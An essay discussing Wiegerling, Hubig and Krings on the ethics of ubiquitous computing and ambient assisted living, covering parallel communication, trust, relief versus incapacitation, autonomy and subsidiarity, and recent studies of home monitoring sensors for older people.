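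The technology in the lorries made workers visible to managers, but this does not make the system visible to the people it affects, as Wiegerling and Hubig want. The smart office could record an employee's whole day without her knowing anything about the categories it used. Hilty observes that complete transparency of processes creates incentives to automate decisions based on indicators, so more transparency for management may lead to more silent classification.

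The partners in the watch project wanted to hide the check out of tact and commercial interest, motives for invisibility that Wiegerling does not discuss. A customer with a genuine watch might well have preferred not to see the check. The sales assistant's difficulty also supports the point that control requires more than awareness.

Neither project involved the full process that Wiegerling describes. In the road control rooms, staff watched the screens but communicated mostly by mobile phone, and used cameras and satellite tracking mainly as a backup. The cases are evidence of how organisations came to want the data, but not much evidence of what happens once software acts on it by itself.

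### Parallel communication

The Stuttgart group proposes keeping the smooth service and adding a separate channel for talking about it. Wiegerling (2007) presented the idea in *Das Grundproblem des UbiComp und das Stuttgarter Konzept der Parallelkommunikation*, at a computer science conference in Bremen, as an attempt to address the disappearance of the interface and the loss of experiences of resistance.

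Hubig develops this point in more detail. He argues that people normally learn how a medium shapes their actions from differences between what they intended and what they got, which he calls "traces". When a system acts on assumed preferences, users no longer have a definite intention to compare with the result, so the traces disappear. Designers must then produce them in another way.

Hubig wants this communication to begin before a system goes into general use, ideally in pilot projects. Developers, service providers and users would discuss the sensors, how the system forms stereotypes, how far users can depart from the expected type, and how much privacy they must give up. They would improve the system until people could recognise what normal use looks like and judge its risks. In the smart office, staff could object at this stage to the use of departure times as a sign of ambition. German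 works councils already have a say in introducing equipment that monitors employees' behaviour or performance, so part of the institution needed for such discussions exists.

During use, a user puzzled by a result could ask the system what information the result is based on, how it has classified her situation and what kind of user the service suits. She could then continue, change how she uses the system or leave it temporarily. The system could also start the exchange. In Hubig's example, an assistance system's sensors register that the user has become less alert because she relies on it, and the system then offers a conversation about how she has been using it.

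Society would also need forums, supported by monitoring, to discuss whether collective use has proved its worth. Participants would compare what happened with what users wanted, what the system assumed they wanted, and what developers and providers wanted. Individuals cannot make this comparison alone, because they see only their own results.

Hubig mainly asks whether the systems allow such conflicts at all, and he leaves open how to resolve them. He gives users a chance to contest the types but not a veto, so an employer could explain the types fully, listen to every complaint and still keep using the types.

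A more serious problem with explanations on demand is that they depend on somebody being puzzled, and the employee, like the job seeker with the incomplete list of vacancies, has no reason to be. The system would not start a conversation either, since her behaviour keeps matching its prediction. Hubig offers a better answer elsewhere in the article by requiring that users be able to see the options on offer as part of a catalogue of possible ones. A button marked "show all projects" would help her more than an explanation she never thinks to request. The public forums could also help if monitoring showed that people who leave early hardly ever see projects in other cities.

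### How much openness a system can bear

Phillips and Wiegerling raise an objection to the remedies proposed in their own journal issue. They write that too much openness to discussion "defeats the purpose of UbiComp" and that at some point the user must trust the system. For example, someone who had to approve every adjustment of the office lighting would be better off with an ordinary light switch.

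They reply that engagement at the political level, especially about privacy and autonomy, can build the trust people need to use seamless systems comfortably. Hubig's scheme fits this reply, because most of the discussion takes place in pilot projects and public forums, while everyday users hear explanations only when they ask for them. Phillips and Wiegerling also summarise a contribution by Hofkirchner and colleagues, who proposed a two-stage model for systems designed to persuade people, in which users explicitly agree to the goals. In the office, an employee might agree that the software should look for projects that advance her career. She would not have to approve every selection, and she could judge the results against that goal.

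Heesen and Siemoneit, whom Phillips and Wiegerling cite for the political reply, are more doubtful that anyone can build trust. Developers of radio chips were then complaining about negative publicity and wanted to cultivate trust among selected user groups. Heesen and Siemoneit reject such "trust management". They argue that trust, like happiness, usually arises as a side effect of something done for another purpose. Trust needs reliable data protection, users who understand the system (for instance through parallel communication), and the option to stay out without losing access to important services and information. A public debate held only to win acceptance would therefore miss its aim.

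Political trust also cannot fully replace checking. Hubig describes institutional trust as trust that others follow rules, and he requires that people know the rules and can compare them with what happens. A works council may reach an agreement that departure times will not affect careers, but someone still has to check whether the software complies. This task suits an auditor or a council member with access to the system better than an employee who wants to get on with her work.

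There is little evidence on how well any of this would work in practice. Dietrich (2018), in *Alltägliches Handeln in intelligenten Systemen*, a dissertation for which Hubig was the first examiner, noted that Wiegerling and Hubig had made design proposals that had not been implemented or tested. Dietrich developed a method for giving users access to parts of a system's workings, such as the intermediate steps of its classification or data on its performance in different conditions. He applied it to self-tracking systems that identify leisure activities from body-worn sensors, and ran two user studies with 15 participants each. These participants knew they were wearing sensors and looked back at activities they could remember. They could therefore compare the system's interpretation with their own knowledge, which the employee in the smart office cannot do with a project she has never seen.

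## Assistance for old and sick people: relief and incapacitation

Wiegerling's most practical piece, *Entlastung vs. Entmündigung* (2014), deals with smart environments for people who need help with washing, walking or medicines. An employee who distrusts a smart office can leave it in the evening, but for these people the monitored building may be their home, and leaving the system may mean losing the help. The title contrasts relief, in which technology or institutions take over burdens, with incapacitation, in which a person loses the standing to decide her own affairs. *Entmündigung* was also the German name for declaring an adult legally incompetent, a procedure that Germany abolished in 1992.

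Although Wiegerling is a critic of smart environments, he holds that an ageing society cannot ease its problems humanely without assistive systems, because it seems too late to find enough staff to care for old, disabled and sick people. Money is short, relatives have jobs, and many people no longer live among family or neighbours they know. He regards a society of lasting mutual support as something people long for but cannot realistically expect. He expects the systems to cause some isolation, which contact through media may partly make up for, and he remarks that one could cynically say the systems also soothe relatives' consciences.

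Ambient assisted living (AAL) is the name for networked home systems that monitor and support people. It grew out of the wider vision of ambient intelligence, and its promoters hope to save money as well as meet a need. They also want to serve young and healthy people. Wiegerling notes that this wider use could make the systems easier to introduce in care, because people would already be used to them when they fell ill.

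One of Wiegerling's examples is an implant that continuously measures a diabetic's blood sugar and releases insulin to match, so that the patient no longer has to keep checking and injecting. Many diabetics now wear pumps outside the body that spare them much of this. They can read their glucose level on a screen and suspend the insulin, so this kind of relief does not require the interface to disappear. Wiegerling is more worried about systems meant to detect moods and intentions, which might offer a drug to cheer someone up or put through a call to a friend. Such a system's guess that someone wants to talk to a friend can be checked only by asking her, whereas a blood test can show whether the implant has measured correctly.

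Wiegerling also distinguishes users from beneficiaries. The beneficiary should be the person who receives care, whether or not she operates the system. Nurses, doctors and relatives may also be users, but they benefit only secondarily. The distinction matters for his later demands, in which he mostly refers to "the user". For example, a daughter may find a system clear and easy to control while her mother has no idea what it reports.

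### Gehlen's idea of relief

The German philosopher and sociologist Arnold Gehlen made relief a central idea of his anthropology in *Der Mensch* (1940). As Wiegerling summarises him, humans are biologically deficient beings, since other animals have surer instincts and sharper senses. No environment suits humans as it is, so they have to act and create the conditions they live in. Learning is already a form of relief, because someone who has mastered a skill can use it without responding afresh to every change in the situation, which frees energy for other purposes. People then put much of their effort into an infrastructure that meets their needs reliably, such as a waterworks, instead of meeting each need as it arises.

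Gehlen also warned that habits tie people to the past and make them sluggish. Where technology has secured survival, he thought, people may have surplus drive that they turn aggressively against others or themselves.

Gehlen's theory explains why help can let a person do more. Someone who no longer uses up her strength on buttons and stairs may have enough left to visit a friend. But the deficits he describes are those of the whole species, so they don't show how much help a particular person should have. Wiegerling limits relief on the ground that a completely relieved person would have nothing left to decide and would have abdicated as a moral subject, because responsibility presupposes choice. He therefore asks what a system relieves someone of, and for what purpose.

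### Autonomy, dignity and subsidiarity

Wiegerling names three principles that must limit the use of assistive systems. One is autonomy, a concept he takes from Kant, which means that individuals can in principle use their reason to manage their daily affairs without being directed by others and to make all decisions about how they live, as long as they do not endanger the autonomy of others. Nobody fully achieves this in a complex society, so he treats it as an ideal. When illness or disability restricts a person's autonomy, society must help her do as much as possible herself.

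If a person cannot regain her autonomy, others must still respect her dignity, which means treating her as if she were autonomous. They may never treat her merely as an object or question the value of her life. Wiegerling adds that people can negotiate values but not dignity.

Subsidiarity, a principle from Catholic social teaching, means in care that nobody should be relieved of what they can decide and do themselves, even if taking over would benefit the economy. It gives designers more guidance than the other two principles do. If a man can still cook but forgets to turn off the stove, an automatic cut-off respects subsidiarity better than delivered meals do.

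Subsidiarity makes better sense, though, as protecting a person's right to decide which tasks to hand over. Read literally, the principle would also forbid a lift for anyone who can climb stairs. Someone who needs forty minutes to dress may prefer to have help and spend the time on something else.

Wiegerling leaves severe dementia and the use of machines to prolong the lives of coma patients out of his discussion, because he thinks these cases no longer raise the question of autonomy, only that of dignity. But dementia usually develops gradually, and a woman who can no longer manage her bank account may still know that she doesn't want a camera in her bedroom. Wiegerling's view that autonomy is relative to a person's physical and mental abilities would let him include her.

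### Signs of incapacitation

Wiegerling names several signs that relief has become incapacitation:

- Others see a person only in her role as someone old, sick or disabled. He grants that assistive systems always deal with people in roles, much as they rely on user stereotypes. The harm comes when the role stands for the whole person and leaves her no room to decide.
- The system withholds options from her, even for her supposed good. He means a manageable number of options, since too many can also discourage people from acting.
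- She cannot leave the system even for a short time.
- The system's makers claim that it can detect her feelings and "real" intentions.

He rejects this last claim on the Kantian grounds that a person belongs to a world of freedom as well as the world of causes, so no causal model can capture her autonomy. This argument doesn't show that detecting moods is wrong, since a nurse also reads them from a patient's face. A simpler objection is that if a system may override what a woman says because it has calculated what she really wants, nothing she says can count as a refusal.

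Wiegerling recognises that people cannot always control the systems that help them. Most are laypeople, who understand less as the technology grows more complex. Some are too ill, frail or disabled to operate it, and others temporarily cannot. He does not regard this lack of control as incapacitation, provided that the system has simple controls, can display its functions and lets users switch them off. It must also let users leave temporarily, unless their survival depends on it.

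Simple controls mainly help laypeople. Someone who cannot operate any device needs another person to act on her instructions. Wiegerling does not say this, although his distinction between user and beneficiary would have allowed him to.

His exception to the right of exit is also unclear. In one passage it covers support that a person needs to survive, but in his conclusions he makes an exception for a system's function of preserving life and protecting people from hazards, which could be read much more broadly. Almost every assistive system protects against some hazard, so on the broader reading hardly anyone could leave such a system. The narrower exception fits his argument better, but it is still stricter than German law. A competent adult in Germany may refuse life-sustaining treatment, including a ventilator, so it would be odd if she could not have a sensor that calls an ambulance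 switched off.

### Declining a medication reminder

In his chapter for Kinder-Kurlanda and Ehrwein Nihan, Wiegerling lists medication reminders among the uses of ambient assisted living. He also defends the right to decide against reason, or against what most of society considers reasonable. Suppose a retired teacher has a dispenser that reminds her to take a water tablet for her heart. She skips the tablet on concert evenings because it would make her need the toilet often. The dispenser rings three times and then messages her daughter.

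Wiegerling's demands allow the reminder, but the teacher must be able to find out about the message, choose "not today" as well as "taken", and silence the dispenser until morning. If "taken" is the only button that stops the ringing, she will probably press it, and her doctor will see a false record. Withholding the other options therefore makes the system less safe as well as more paternalistic. One missed water tablet is unlikely to endanger her life, so the exception for survival does not apply. It might apply to some other drugs, but Wiegerling doesn't say how large the risk must be.

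The case is harder if she doesn't respond. The dispenser cannot detect whether she has refused the tablet, forgotten it or fallen ill. Wiegerling concedes that temporarily restricting someone's standing to decide may match her longer-term intentions better than unconditionally respecting a passing mood. But someone has to know those intentions, and he distrusts claims that a system can know them. The teacher could settle the question by stating her intentions in advance. On a good day, she might agree that the dispenser should alert her daughter after twelve hours without a response.

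Wiegerling also finds the vision of autonomous technology as a silent companion and protector logically absurd. He argues that a truly autonomous system would no longer be a tool and would refuse to serve us. This follows only if "autonomous" means setting one's own ends, as it does for him. Engineers usually mean that a system works without constant instruction, and a protector can be autonomous in that sense without contradiction. Even a system that set its own ends might still serve us, just as a nurse could refuse to come to work but usually comes. If the teacher's dispenser withholds a second tablet, it does so because somebody programmed a limit, and she needs to know who set it and how to challenge it.

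### Krings's response

Three months later, Krings (2014), a colleague at the same Karlsruhe institute, responded in the same journal with *Technische Assistenz- und Pflegesysteme in Zeiten des demografischen Wandels*, which draws on sociology and on feminist criticism of science and technology. She describes her article as a change of perspective more than a rebuttal, and says she is not arguing against introducing such systems.

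Krings objects that Wiegerling regularly groups the old, the sick and the disabled together, as if they were separate from "normal" people. Old people alone differ widely in their circumstances and outlook, and some people reject the label others give them. She cites a deaf American couple, described by the philosopher Michael Sandel, who regarded deafness as a cultural identity and chose a sperm donor from a family with five generations of deafness. In her view, incapacitation starts well before anyone installs a device, and researchers can contribute to it by how they describe ageing.

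Wiegerling partly answers Krings's complaint about his starting point. He counts reducing people to such roles as a sign of incapacitation, and in the 2015 chapter he says that age, disability or mental frailty does not by itself make people unable to run their own lives. In his three reasons for lack of control, he also groups people by what they can do at a given time, and the first reason applies to almost everyone. But the complaint still stands, because he never asks what old people themselves want.

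She also criticises him for taking the need for technology for granted. She accepts that statistics point to a growing need for care, but the forecasts usually leave out social and institutional conditions, as well as the mistakes in health and education policy that helped cause the shortage of qualified carers. Firms looking for new markets and institutions hoping to save money have their own reasons for promoting technical solutions.

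Wiegerling acknowledges the economic motives and warns that a system that puts economy first can conceal inhumane conditions. His argument that assistive systems are needed is weaker. He gives no figures for the claim that it is too late to find enough staff, and his bibliography consists of three books on anthropology and the philosophy of technology. He also maintains that society must use every technical means of relief, but this doesn't follow even if some assistive systems are indispensable.

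Krings's remaining objection is that Wiegerling confines autonomy to choices within technical care. This is unfair to his definition, which she quotes, because it covers all decisions about a person's way of life, presumably including whether to live with such a system at all. But the objection is fair to his practical demands, since he asks for options and a temporary exit but never for a human helper as an alternative. If there are too few carers, a woman who switches off her system may find that nobody comes instead, and her right to leave then does little for her. Krings holds that finding out what someone wants requires repeated bodily contact between carer and patient, and that technical measurement is more precise but puts distance between them.

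Wiegerling does not seem to have published a direct reply. He comes closer to her position in a later article on digital health care, *Ethische Dimensionen der Digitalisierung im Gesundheitswesen* (Wiegerling and Heil 2019). Wiegerling and Heil argue that patients, doctors and nurses must play a major part in decisions because only they can close the gap between data and reality. They also expect that people who stay out of preventive programmes will more often lose advantages than face penalties. Exercising a right to switch off a monitor could likewise cost people money if an insurer offered discounts to those who left it on.

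### What residents can see, refuse and switch off

Recent studies of home monitoring give mixed evidence on whether Wiegerling's conditions hold. Oh, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *I had eyes on me to help me*, interviewed 30 people in Philadelphia with mild cognitive impairment who lived alone and had spent a year with a depth sensor in the living room. The sensor turned their bodies into silhouettes and recorded their gait to detect early signs that they might fall.

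The researchers explained the device and obtained informed consent before installing it, so participants could refuse. Of the 78 people who enrolled, 67 completed the year, two died and nine withdrew, for reasons such as technical problems or inactivity. Some participants found it reassuring to see what appeared on the monitor, and the researchers showed them their data at the final interview. One woman became uneasy after television reports about spying, but did not ask the team to remove the sensor or shut it off. Apparently she would have had to ask, which made opting out harder than it would have been with a switch within reach.

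Most participants welcomed the monitoring, and some said they felt safer because somebody was watching over them. But they remained aware of the sensor, although it was designed to be unobtrusive. Some avoided walking about undressed, and others wore thick coats at home. Wiegerling asks for this awareness, and for some of them it made home less comfortable. One woman told the team, "You can't do this without coming back and talking with us", which supports Krings's emphasis on human contact.

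The conditions were favourable, since the researchers visited every three months, telephoned in between, and interviewed only people who had stayed in the study to the end. The sensor also only monitored people, while Wiegerling worries most about systems that act.

Making a device more noticeable can cause problems. In the interview study *Older Adults' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Passive Sensors to Measure Loneliness*, some participants hardly noticed the sensors, while others found their light intrusive at night. Wiegerling's demand is compatible with both reactions, because he asks that people be able to call up a system's functions, not that the system display them constantly.

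In *Adopting and embedding home sensors in social care*, Wherton, Stockwell and colleagues (2025) studied three English councils that use sensors on doors, fridges, beds and elsewhere to detect changes in people's routines. Depending on the council, a monitoring team, a care provider or the family watches the sensor data on a dashboard. In Wiegerling's terms, the people watching are the users, and the older person whose routine they can see is the beneficiary. Many of the residents live alone with some cognitive impairment, so they fall between full competence and severe dementia, a range that Wiegerling's article hardly discusses.

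The evaluation has the same imbalance, since Wherton and colleagues interviewed 51 staff and other professionals and 16 family or informal carers, but only three people who lived with the sensors. Three people are too few to show whether residents generally understand the systems or feel free to turn them off. Interviewees reported greater independence and safety, but the researchers found limited evidence for these benefits and could not obtain the data for an economic analysis. They also describe fitting the sensors into everyday care as labour-intensive, so councils cannot assume the technology will make up for staff shortages.
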